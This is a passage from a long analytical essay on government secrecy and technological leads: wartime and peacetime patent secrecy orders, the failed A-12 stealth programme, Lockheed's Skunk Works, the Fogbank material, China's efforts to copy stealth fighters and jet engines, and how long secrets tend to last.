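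The task force asserted these gains without testing them. In microwave electronics, the war had trained a generation of engineers in radar and paid for their laboratories, and they would have found work in the field even if the wartime reports had stayed secret. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors, which gave them a commercial reason to work on reactors at about the time they could read the research. The task force also noted that reactor work sped up in other countries, so openness helped rivals too.

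The transistor is the most persuasive example, because many companies improved it and learned from one another. Bell Laboratories, which invented it, licensed it widely, but no one can know how the transistor would have developed in secret. Openness very likely helped in all these fields, though these examples are not enough to tell how much.

### How the time is lost

Two groups that don't know about each other may solve the same problem twice. In 1985, CIA analysts reported that "extraordinary compartmentalization" of information in Soviet computing, especially about technologies with possible military uses, led to much duplicated work. They also suspected that the Soviet Union had too few experienced programmers with clearances to finish all its priority projects on time.

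The CIA listed compartmentalisation among nine unranked causes of the Soviet lag. The others included rigid planning, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and quarrels between ministries. Some institutes may have kept their work to themselves out of rivalry, which would have continued without secrecy rules. The finding is still useful because the Soviet Union hid far more of its research than the United States did, so the harm from secrecy should be easier to see there.

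Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes, so a secret project can run for years with a flaw that an outsider would have spotted. The task force warned that the tight limits of special access were more likely than not to hold back difficult technical work. It reviewed one special access programme, Eighth Card, and decided that the programme should never have had those limits. Special access had been less harmful during the Second World War, when most of the best scientists worked full-time inside the secret programmes. By 1970 many of the best were outside them or gave them only part of their time.

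These barriers often stop colleagues more effectively than spies, because an honest engineer without the right clearance stays out, while a spy such as Klaus Fuchs may already have clearance. The task force similarly said that classification may keep information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

Laboratories doing highly classified work told the task force that recruiting the most brilliant people was getting harder. Scientists in secret work become isolated, and few of their peers can judge what they do. One member predicted that if this continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. Within that decade Lockheed built and flew Have Blue, so the prediction looks wrong, at least for aircraft. Secrecy was probably only one reason for the recruiting difficulty, because the Vietnam War was also putting scientists off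 military work in 1970.

Finally, inventors cannot improve on an idea they have never heard of. This loss is the easiest to measure, because patents cite the earlier inventions they build on.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to hold back a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941 an applicant who broke the order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25. The share was 38% for radar and 45% for cryptography. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

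In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used the sudden end of the secrecy orders to measure their effects. He traced 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He could compare these patents with others from the period, including 13,131 for inventions that officials had reviewed and decided not to keep secret. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

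Officials chose the more important inventions to hide, so simply comparing secret patents with others would have been misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore compared firms, and then patents, that had been under secrecy to different degrees.

For firms, he worked out what share of each firm's wartime applications in a field, such as electronics or chemicals, the government had ordered secret. He then looked at whether the firm filed any patent in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. His sample included only firms that had patented in the field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order there. In simplified form, he estimated

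change in the chance of patenting = β × share of wartime applications under secrecy orders

In the table, β is the estimated difference, in percentage points, between a firm whose wartime applications in the field were all secret and a firm with almost none secret.

| Period | All firms | Firms without wartime research contracts | Small firms (under 20 patents before 1940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | −27 | −40 | −67 |
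| 1951–55 | −30 | −38 | −65 |
| 1956–60 | −25 | −26 | −40 |

Most firms fell between these extremes. On these figures, a firm with half its applications secret was about 11 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–50 than a firm with a tenth of them secret (0.4 × 27). The effect lasted until at least 1960, when this part of the study ends. There was no clear effect on large firms or on firms that had research contracts with the government's wartime science office. Heavily affected firms were also less likely to patent in any field, so some of them did not just move their research to other fields.

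Firms may have kept inventing after the war but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because large firms can rely on trade secrets more easily and would have reacted more strongly if firms had simply switched to them. Lost war business may also explain part of the drop in patenting, since a firm with mostly secret patents had probably turned to war products and would have lost customers in 1945 even without secrecy orders. But it cannot easily explain why the drop lasted fifteen years, or why government research contractors, who also did war work, escaped it.

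Gross found less evidence about commercial use. He searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. The comparison covers only one company, and other products may have served the same purposes in the meantime.

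### A missing generation of inventions

The secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was secret for only a few months. If secrecy blocks later work, it should have reduced citations more for the older patents. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year that officials had reviewed but not made secret. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were about 6 percentage points less likely ever to be cited by a later patent. Those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely, as one would expect if officials kept the more important inventions secret. The gap of 13 points is his estimate of the harm from the longer secrecy.

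The conclusion that secrecy slowed research would be wrong if officials had become choosier during the war, since the later secrets would then have been better inventions to begin with. The records suggest that officials became, if anything, less choosy, ordering secrecy for about 25% of the patent applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. Secrecy also made no difference to how often firms cited their own earlier patents, which they could read all along.

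Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited the patents that had been kept secret for a long time about as often as the others. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of improvements but did not permanently lose the inventions.

The secrecy orders seem to have hidden the inventions from the public. Gross listed words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and counted how often other patents and books used them each year. The use of words from secret patents, such as "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years, while words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no jump.

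This test has limits. The government was also censoring and classifying much of this work in other ways, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have made "fission" a common word in 1945 whatever the Patent Office did. The test also counts only words in print, so it could not have detected the information Fuchs gave Moscow.

It is also uncertain whether the United States as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been small, though Gross had no comparable field without secrecy orders. Radar was one of these fields, and its rapid growth before the government released anything weakens the task force's claim about microwave electronics.

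### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Officials discussed a peacetime version of the policy in August 1945, and some feared that it would drive inventors away from the patent system and slow technical progress. Congress still passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law used in 1978 to stop George Davida from disclosing his encryption device. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. An order now lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can appeal within the government and sue for compensation, although a House committee found in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

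Inventors have little warning that the government may order their work kept secret, because its list of sensitive subjects is itself secret (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The latest public version dates from 1971 and includes solar cells and inflatable boats. Nestor also argues that a 2013 change in patent law weakened the Invention Secrecy Act by making it easier to publish an invention before applying for a patent, since a secrecy order cannot make published information secret again.

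The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's own figures for each financial year, which ends in September.

| Financial year | Orders in force at the end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

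*Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007), from the Federation of American Scientists, put the total number of secrecy orders at 5,002 in 2007. The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the new orders in 2024, but the figures don't show why the number jumped. The patent lawyer Steve Hansen gave a total of 6,543, without a source, in his video *Your patent sucks* (February 2026). Even so, few patent applications receive an order. The patent office issued about one for every 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015, compared with one in 25 during the war.

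*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) provides the best peacetime measurement of the harm. It studies patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that were kept secret for a time, about four years on average. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the paper looks at the earlier inventions that the secret patents built on. Suppose two similar antennas from 1980 each lead to an improvement in 1985, and the government makes one improvement secret and publishes the other. If secrecy blocks later work, inventors should then build less on the antenna whose improvement was kept secret.

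Researchers compared 1,313 patents whose later improvements had become secret with 3,176 whose improvements had not. They matched the patents by field, year, and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. While the orders were in force, about 40% fewer new inventions built on the first group, and the shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders.

Some of the missing inventions may exist but be secret, since an agency that hides one improvement may well hide the next. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar drop among firms outside the defence industry, which suggests hidden inventions are not the main explanation.

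Their result is hard to reconcile with one of Gross's. Most peacetime orders fall on government employees and contractors, but Gross found no effect on citations to contractors' patents. The wartime science office let its contractors ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so other people could still build on them. Peacetime agencies may have been less willing to allow such sharing. If so, the damage from a secrecy order depends a good deal on how many people are still allowed to know about the invention and use it.

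## How secrecy helps and harms weapons programmes

The US Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers, was a special access programme from the start, and few people were in a position to notice that it was failing. In January 1991 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, refused to spend more on it, and the Navy cancelled the contract before any A-12 had flown. The programme had cost about $3 billion by then, according to *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991), a summary by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

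### Why the A-12 was late

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract together in January 1988. The government agreed to pay all costs up to $4.4 billion and to split further costs with the companies up to $4.8 billion, beyond which the companies would pay everything. According to GAO (1991), the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion by the time the programme was cancelled. The first flight had slipped from June 1990 to September 1992. In return for its spending, the government had received six design reviews and enough data to fill about 125 file drawers.

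The companies building the A-12 struggled most with composites, the light layered materials they planned to use for much of the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), neither had enough experience with them. They had also allowed only nine months to get from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. Engineers released drawings late, which delayed the tools and then the parts, and the aircraft became about 8,000 pounds overweight. The Navy had not asked for a prototype, so the companies ran into these problems while already preparing to build the real aircraft.

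The two partners also distrusted each other. They were competing on opposing teams to build the Air Force's next fighter, and a Pentagon analyst told the magazine that each held back technology that could have helped the A-12. This was ordinary commercial secrecy, which would have existed even if the aircraft had been public.

### What the government did not tell its contractors

The companies also blamed government secrecy. In December 1990 they asked for another $1.4 billion, arguing in part that the Navy had failed to disclose its "superior knowledge" of facts vital to their work. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) records the claim without naming the facts. In the lawsuit that followed, the companies said that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth that it had gained from earlier secret aircraft. Lockheed, which had built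 the F-117, and Northrop, which had built the B-2, were not on the A-12 team.

No court decided whether this was true. The government argued that a full hearing would expose military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that in such a case judges should leave both sides where they stood. The companies and the government settled in 2014.

The A-12 contractors' claim that secrecy hurt their work is plausible. Lockheed had struggled for a long time with coatings on the F-117, and access to that experience might have saved the A-12's engineers some failed attempts. But the companies knew about the gaps in their knowledge when they accepted a fixed price, and with a billion dollars at stake, they had a reason to blame somebody else. Lockheed's lessons would also have helped only partly, because the F-117 was made of flat panels and the A-12 had a large composite wing.

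### Warnings that went nowhere

Cheney told Congress on 26 April 1990 that the A-12 was in good shape. On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors announced that they would exceed the contract's ceiling price by more than they could absorb. Officials had been hearing warnings for almost a year.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Forecast | What happened to it |
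|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million over the ceiling | The programme manager reported a lower estimate |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over | They withdrew it after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's head of procurement disagreed |
| March 1990 | Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | $1 billion over | The head of procurement did not press it |
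| May 1990 | The contractors, to the programme manager | Over the ceiling | An admiral kept it from the Navy's head of procurement |

Special access restrictions did the most damage in Christle's case. He worked for the Pentagon's procurement chief, John Betti, but nobody showed him the A-12's monthly cost reports until 26 March 1990. He compared them with the records of earlier aircraft and reached his estimate within a day or two. He said the trouble was easy to see in the figures. If he had received the reports in the summer of 1989, when the Navy's analyst was already worried, Cheney's review of the programme that winter could have started from Christle's estimate.

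Security rules also hampered government cost reviewers who visited General Dynamics in January 1990. They had to hand their notes to the company, which was to check them for secrets and send them on. One set disappeared, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the procedure seemed to follow the rules, but objected to any rule that gave a contractor control over the notes of the people reviewing it.

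Even so, secrecy explains only part of the failure. The first two warnings came from people who had access, and managers set them aside. Betti had Christle's estimate for two months before the contractors confirmed the problem, and dismissed Christle as a "new kid on the block". Government auditors at both factories could see the accounts but did not make the required checks. The contractors also had a reason to keep their cost forecasts low, because a forecast above the ceiling would have reduced their monthly payments. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid the contractors by $227 million.

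Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that the existing controls would have caught the problem if people had used them properly. The inspector general accepted his report in full, but asked Cheney to look at how the Pentagon oversaw special access programmes in general. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1990) quoted the Navy report's description of the habit behind the affair as an "abiding cultural problem", and added that cover-ups to protect sensitive projects were far from unusual.

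Secrecy probably made ignoring warnings more dangerous. Officials kept Cheney's staff away from the A-12 and passed on information by word of mouth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so a manager who ignored a warning had fewer outsiders to answer to. The lack of oversight went beyond the A-12. In a separate review, GAO found that the Air Force and the Navy did not routinely tell the Pentagon's security overseer when they started or ended special access programmes, although the rules required it.

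With more openness, the A-12 would probably still have been late and too heavy, because its composites were hard to make. But Cheney would have known sooner, and the Navy might not have ordered six aircraft the day before the problems were disclosed.

### Did secrecy make Lockheed fast?

Many engineers think secrecy speeds up a project, because people who don't know about it cannot hold meetings about it, add requirements or ask for reports. Lockheed's Skunk Works is the usual example. The table compares how long companies took from winning a contract to first flight.

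| Aircraft | Secret? | Contract or selection | First flight | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YF-16 (General Dynamics prototype) | No | April 1972 | February 1974 | 22 |
| Have Blue (Lockheed test aircraft) | Yes | April 1976 | December 1977 | 20 |
| F-117 (Lockheed) | Yes | November 1978 | June 1981 | 31 |
| A-12, as planned | Yes | January 1988 | June 1990 | 29 |
| A-12, forecast at cancellation | Yes | January 1988 | September 1992 | 56 |

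Lockheed was also cheaper. By the Air Force's figures, the whole F-117 fleet cost about $2.5 billion to build. The Navy paid the A-12 contractors $2.7 billion and got no aircraft. The comparison overstates Lockheed's advantage, because the F-117 figure leaves out development, nearly all the A-12 money went to development, and prices rose between the two programmes.

Both the F-117 and the A-12 were special access programmes, so secrecy cannot be the reason one succeeded and the other failed. The YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, was not secret, yet it flew almost as soon after its contract as Have Blue did. General Dynamics built it in Fort Worth, where the company's secret A-12 project later moved slowly and ran into serious trouble.

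Have Blue and the YF-16 were small projects that only had to show that an idea worked. The A-12's builders had to design a full combat aircraft for carriers while preparing to build hundreds. The work was split between two companies in two cities, with final assembly in a third city. Lockheed developed the F-117 only after Have Blue had flown, so it had already made some of its mistakes on a cheap aircraft.

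Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, had separate rules for keeping projects small and keeping them secret. One restricted the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", and another strictly controlled outsiders' access. But he also wanted a monthly review of the project's expected final cost, the figure that managers of the Navy's A-12 kept from their superiors.

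Small size therefore seems to have mattered more than secrecy. Secrecy may still have helped Lockheed to stay small, because officials can turn visitors away more easily when they lack clearance. Have Blue was also a harder technical problem than the YF-16, so it might have taken longer without secrecy. The five cases in the table are too few to settle that, and people remember the Skunk Works' successes better than the secret projects that failed.

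### Fogbank

The Navy also risked losing what it had learned on the A-12. It wanted to buy some of the stealth and manufacturing technology for the replacement programme, but dropped the idea in 1991 when the programme's budget no longer included the money. The contractors sold some items for salvage and moved others to different projects. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992) warned that if the Navy waited for the lawsuit to end, it could have to pay to develop the same technology again.

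American nuclear weapons makers had to pay twice for a material called Fogbank, whose composition is secret. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, once called it an "interstage material", so outside experts think it sits between the fission and fusion stages of a hydrogen bomb. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the 1990s the government shut the production line and dismantled all but a small pilot plant.

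In 2000 NNSA decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and look for a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an argument over safety rules. NNSA also did less work in the pilot plant than planned and put off work on a substitute until 2007.

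In March 2007 NNSA discovered that its final batches were faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost of the trouble at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited

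In a reply in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said it had only had to rebuild a production line from scratch, though it admitted that retirements had made this harder. An article in a Los Alamos journal, described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, explains how both GAO and NNSA could be partly right. Engineers reconstructed the process from old records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work properly, because the warhead depended on an impurity in the old material. They had to change the process to restore the impurity.

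The recipe had survived, but it was not enough. The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could hardly have recorded it or taught it to successors. Better records would have helped with other steps but probably not with this one.

GAO blamed the year's delay to the W76-1 warhead on poor management of a known risk and did not list secrecy among the causes. It noted that the late opening of the new plant matched the delay almost exactly. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, also faulted NNSA's management of Fogbank in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009). Secrecy may have contributed indirectly. Because Fogbank was classified, no university or outside company published research on it, so the knowledge depended on a few people at one plant. But a material with a single customer would probably have had few makers anyway, and NNSA did get help from private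 industry when needed. Retirements, the closed plant and bad planning are enough to explain most of the delay.

### Weapons that commanders could not use

Secrecy can also keep a finished weapon out of use. The United States held the F-117 back from its 1986 raid on Libya. The Air Force instead sent F-111 bombers, which were easier to see on radar, and lost one with its crew of two. Nobody can say whether F-117s would have done better.

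The people who decided against using the F-117 knew that it existed, but secrecy can also keep officers from learning about a weapon. An officer who has not been told about a weapon cannot include it in a war plan, train crews to work alongside it or arrange the tankers it needs, and he may ask for money to buy something that does the same job. Public examples are rare because the evidence would be in secret plans, but senior officers have complained about the problem. In 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, called the Pentagon's overclassification "unbelievably ridiculous". He was speaking about space, where he thought that hidden capabilities did little to deter anyone.

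In January 2024 John Plumb, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, announced that the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had approved a new classification policy for space programmes, replacing one about twenty years old. It set minimum levels of secrecy and let the armed services move some programmes from special access down to Top Secret. Plumb said this would help the forces that use the systems, and he hoped it would eventually let the United States share more with allies.

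Information that moves to Top Secret is still tightly restricted, but a planner or cost analyst with the clearance and a need for it would no longer have to get onto a separate list for each programme. Christle waited until March 1990 for that kind of access.

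## Which features separated lasting leads from lost ones

The leads in the earlier cases lasted from two months to about half a century. The table gives the length of each lead in years, from the leader's first use of a capability until a rival had an equivalent or, in codebreaking and submarine tracking, until the advantage ended.

| Secret | Years it lasted | How the lead ended | Was having the object enough? | Did use reveal it? | Rival's absorptive capacity |
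|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Nene jet engine | About 3 from the sale | Sale | Almost | Already public | Good |
| Atomic bomb | 4 | Spies and the Smyth Report | Soviets had only a diagram | Yes, that it worked | Good, but short of uranium |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 | Probably independent discovery | No rival had one | Yes, that a better design existed | Good |
| IBM System/360 | 7–8 | Publication and purchase | No | Already public | Poor in chips and disks |
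| Reading Soviet ciphers | About 3 at most | Probably a spy | No object | No | Good, since new pads were enough |
| Rigged Crypto AG machines | 48 | The owners sold the firm | Only for an expert | No | Mostly poor |
| Tracking Soviet submarines | About 30 | Spy, then quieter boats | No object | Apparently not | Good, but with a whole fleet to replace |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 or more | Independent discovery | No | No | Good by the late 1980s |
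| Stealth aircraft | 35 (F-117), 13 (F-22) | Disclosure, theft and rivals' own work | No | Yes, that it worked | Poor at first |
| Google's quantum circuits | 2 months | Independent discovery | No object | Google's announcement did | Very good |

The last column is the easiest to get wrong, because a rival that took a long time to catch up can look weak in hindsight. Its weakness should be judged by what people could have known at the start. The CIA's count of Soviet chip output around 1972 meets that standard. So does Gilli and Gilli's observation that when China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, the only combat aircraft it had experience producing were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The entry for Crypto AG's customers does not meet it, because the main evidence that they lacked skill is that they missed the flaw.

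### The formula in three cases

For three of the cases, the catch-up time (learning time plus building time), in years, is roughly:

- Differential cryptanalysis: 16 + 0 = 16
- IBM System/360: 0 + 8 = 8
- Atomic bomb: 0 + 4 = 4

Secrecy could make a large difference to differential cryptanalysis, where a rival had nothing to build, but almost none to System/360, because IBM had published its architecture. The eight years also include nearly three before a Soviet commission recommended copying IBM, a delay the formula leaves out because it assumes that the rival starts at once.

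The atomic bomb fits the formula less well. Fuchs cut the learning time to zero, and without him the formula would add all the time Soviet physicists needed to find a design. But miners and reactor builders could have kept working during that time, and when learning and building overlap, the catch-up time is shorter than the sum of the two.

### Do secrets last one to five years?

The Defense Science Board's estimate of one to five years was for how long a rival lacks the knowledge, and a rival can have the knowledge long before it has the weapon. The fair way to test the estimate is therefore to check when each secret got out.

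| Secret | Years before a rival or the public had it |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | 0 |
| Google's quantum circuits | 0.2 |
| American reading of Soviet ciphers | About 2 at most |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 2 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 |
| Prime-number method (RSA) | 4 |
| Idea of public keys | 6 |
| How well the US Navy tracked submarines | 7 or more |
| Shape of the F-117 | 10 |
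| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 or more |
| Rigging of Crypto AG's machines | 25 (press report) to 50 (proof) |

The median is four years, which fits the estimate. But no more than four of the eleven secrets lasted between one and five years, so the median is a poor guide to how long any particular secret will last. The bomb design justifies the warning not to count on a secret lasting more than a year. The two longest-lasting secrets were about ciphers, and few people had both the skill and a reason to look for them.

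The lead in stealth aircraft lasted long after the F-117's shape stopped being secret, while the lead in cryptanalysis ended at about the same time as its secrecy.

### Are complex weapons harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli offer a general explanation for long leads like the one in stealth aircraft. They argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary industry and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. They think both conditions held around 1900 and that neither holds for advanced weapons now.

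Their main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, and the tolerances are tiny. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the radar signature.

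Ordinary industry also helps imitators less than it used to. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce delivered a good aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Military engines now need machine tools more precise than any commercial firm uses. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of what they knew.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers, one of them Imperial Germany. Germany took three to five years to match the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906. It did so even though it had little more than a decade of experience with warships at the time of the commissioning, and its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that such ships needed. By 1911 German firms were making turbines as good as British ones, and their six-inch armour stopped shells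 about as well as eight-inch British plate. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, by Gilli and Gilli's figures, 2.3% of German shells and 2.45% of British shells hit their targets.

China's J-20 fighter took about twenty years to go from program launch to service, as the F-22 had, even though China had advantages that should have made copying easy. Its economy grew by about 3,000% between 1991 and 2017, and foreign aerospace firms set up there. Russia licensed its Su-27 fighter to China, and Chinese hackers accessed about fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including stealth fighter designs.

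Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost saving over the F-22 at only 14 to 20%, but their own figures, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give 16 to 30%. That is still modest for an aircraft they consider inferior, though the J-20's price is an outside estimate.

How far the J-20 copied the F-22 is also uncertain. Unlike the F-22, it has small extra wings near the nose, which make it easier to see on radar. Gilli and Gilli take them as a sign that China could not reproduce the American design. But if Chinese engineers wanted a different aircraft, the J-20 is weak evidence of how long copying takes.

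### Chinese jet engines

Engines are better evidence, because China certainly wanted one as good as the F-22's. The F-22's engine lets it cruise faster than sound without afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust. China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015.

China's jet engines performed poorly for a long time. At one point the engines in its version of the Su-27 needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original's. The WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, exploded in a ground test in 2015. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that Chinese engineers still could not work out why their best engines blew up, and that stolen designs often leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together.

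Meanwhile, the J-20 flew with substitute engines. The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023) says that a Chinese engine, the WS-10C, replaced the Russian one in production in 2019. An improved version may have been better than Gilli and Gilli expected, since the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, thought it might let the J-20 cruise slightly above the speed of sound.

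China had been developing the WS-15 engine since the early 1990s, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a J-20 flew with two of them on 28 June 2023, apparently for the first time. In early 2026, The EurAsian Times (2026) described official footage of at least three improved J-20As in the yellow primer that Chinese factories use before delivery, and said series production had reportedly begun the previous December.

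VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* gives the new engine's thrust as 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's engine and 191 for the F-35's. According to 19FortyFive, China had closed the last major gap in its main fighter, but the engine had yet to prove reliable. That reservation is important because the Soviet copy of the Derwent had nearly enough thrust and still wore out early.

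If the WS-15 proves successful, China will have taken more than thirty years to develop it and will have matched the F-22's engine about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. Gilli and Gilli were right that spending and theft would not let China copy the technology quickly. They also expected that American superiority would not erode any time soon, which has been less accurate for fighters. China has built hundreds of J-20s, though none has fought in combat and the National Security Journal site rates them as easier than the F-22 to detect from the side and rear.

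### The replies to Gilli and Gilli

Gilli and Gilli had quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought weapons hardware was easy to copy. Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded in an exchange of letters with Gilli and Gilli in *International Security*.

Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, thought Gilli and Gilli's argument was strong for stealth aircraft but too broad. In a column for The Diplomat, he noted that many industrial countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles. He added that Gilli and Gilli had left out export controls and legal arms deals, and that shared production may spread technology better than hacking does.

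He also thought the battleship and the stealth fighter made a poor comparison. *Dreadnought* combined existing parts, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain built one, whereas stealth required new research. He suggested guided bombs as a closer modern equivalent to *Dreadnought*, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that *Dreadnought* and the F-22 were more alike than Farley thought. *Dreadnought*'s turbines and fire-control equipment were new or still under development, and the F-22 improved on earlier aircraft. Its radar cross-section was the size of a marble, compared with a golf ball for the F-117. Farley remarked that China was still ahead of every country but the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli responded in a second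 article that being second may be worth little when tiny defects can make an aircraft detectable.

This answers the objection about *Dreadnought*, but one weapon from each period is not enough to tell whether copying has become harder or whether fighters were always going to be harder to copy than ships. Jet engines allow a comparison within one technology. Soviet squadrons had copies of the Nene less than three years after Britain first delivered the engine, while China worked on the WS-15 for three decades. That supports Gilli and Gilli's argument that copying has become harder, though Britain sold the Soviet Union the engine it wanted, while nobody sold China the F-22's engine.

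### What the lasting leads had in common

Production skill mattered most where rivals had the information and still fell behind, as with IBM's computers and Chinese engines. Secrecy did not create that skill, and a country whose lead depends on production skill can publish the principle and lose little of its lead. This protection is limited, though, since the Soviet atomic bomb project overcame its lack of experience in four years.

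Secrets about nature or mathematics lasted as long as rivals had no way to find the answer themselves. Few outsiders were working on ciphers like DES in the 1970s, whereas Google had a rival who was already close to the answer.

It also helped to tell few people, as IBM did with its attack. But the coatings used for stealth stayed secret for years after the Pentagon briefed members of Congress on stealth in 1980. Keeping a lead probably depends on how many people know the part that a rival lacks.

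Most of the long-lived secrets were also hard to notice in use, like the flaw in Crypto AG's machines.

Finally, leaders kept their leads longer when they kept improving their technology, as IBM did after System/360 and Britain failed to do in time with the Avon engine. The United States ended F-22 production in 2011, and an Air Force study later put the cost of restarting it at $10 billion, a quarter of the fleet's purchase cost. Gilli and Gilli treat this as the cost of copying an aircraft with all the documents available, though some of the money would presumably replace tools and suppliers rather than recover knowledge.

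Officials in charge of secrecy can directly control only two of these features, how many people are told about a technology and how much its use reveals. They can sometimes keep a rival from realizing there is anything to look for, but they cannot give their own industry skills it lacks.

### The secrets that are missing

None of these cases is a random draw. A secret that has never come out cannot appear in a table, so the record makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose an agency created ten secrets in 1980. Four leaked, after two, four, six and eight years, and six are still safe in 2026. A historian knows only about the four and calculates an average life of five years. The true average is at least

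(2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 6 × 46) ÷ 10 = 29.6 years

Members of the Defense Science Board's task force had clearances and knew of some secrets that had held, so this bias affected them less. Insiders tend to make the opposite mistake, because they count a secret as safe until they learn it has leaked. Fuchs came under suspicion four years after he handed over the bomb design, and Walker spied for 18 years before his arrest.

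The cases also leave out leads that no rival tried to match and most secret projects that failed. Gilli and Gilli's choice of weapon similarly affects their result. If they had compared battleships with ballistic missiles instead of stealth fighters, China would have looked like a fast copier.

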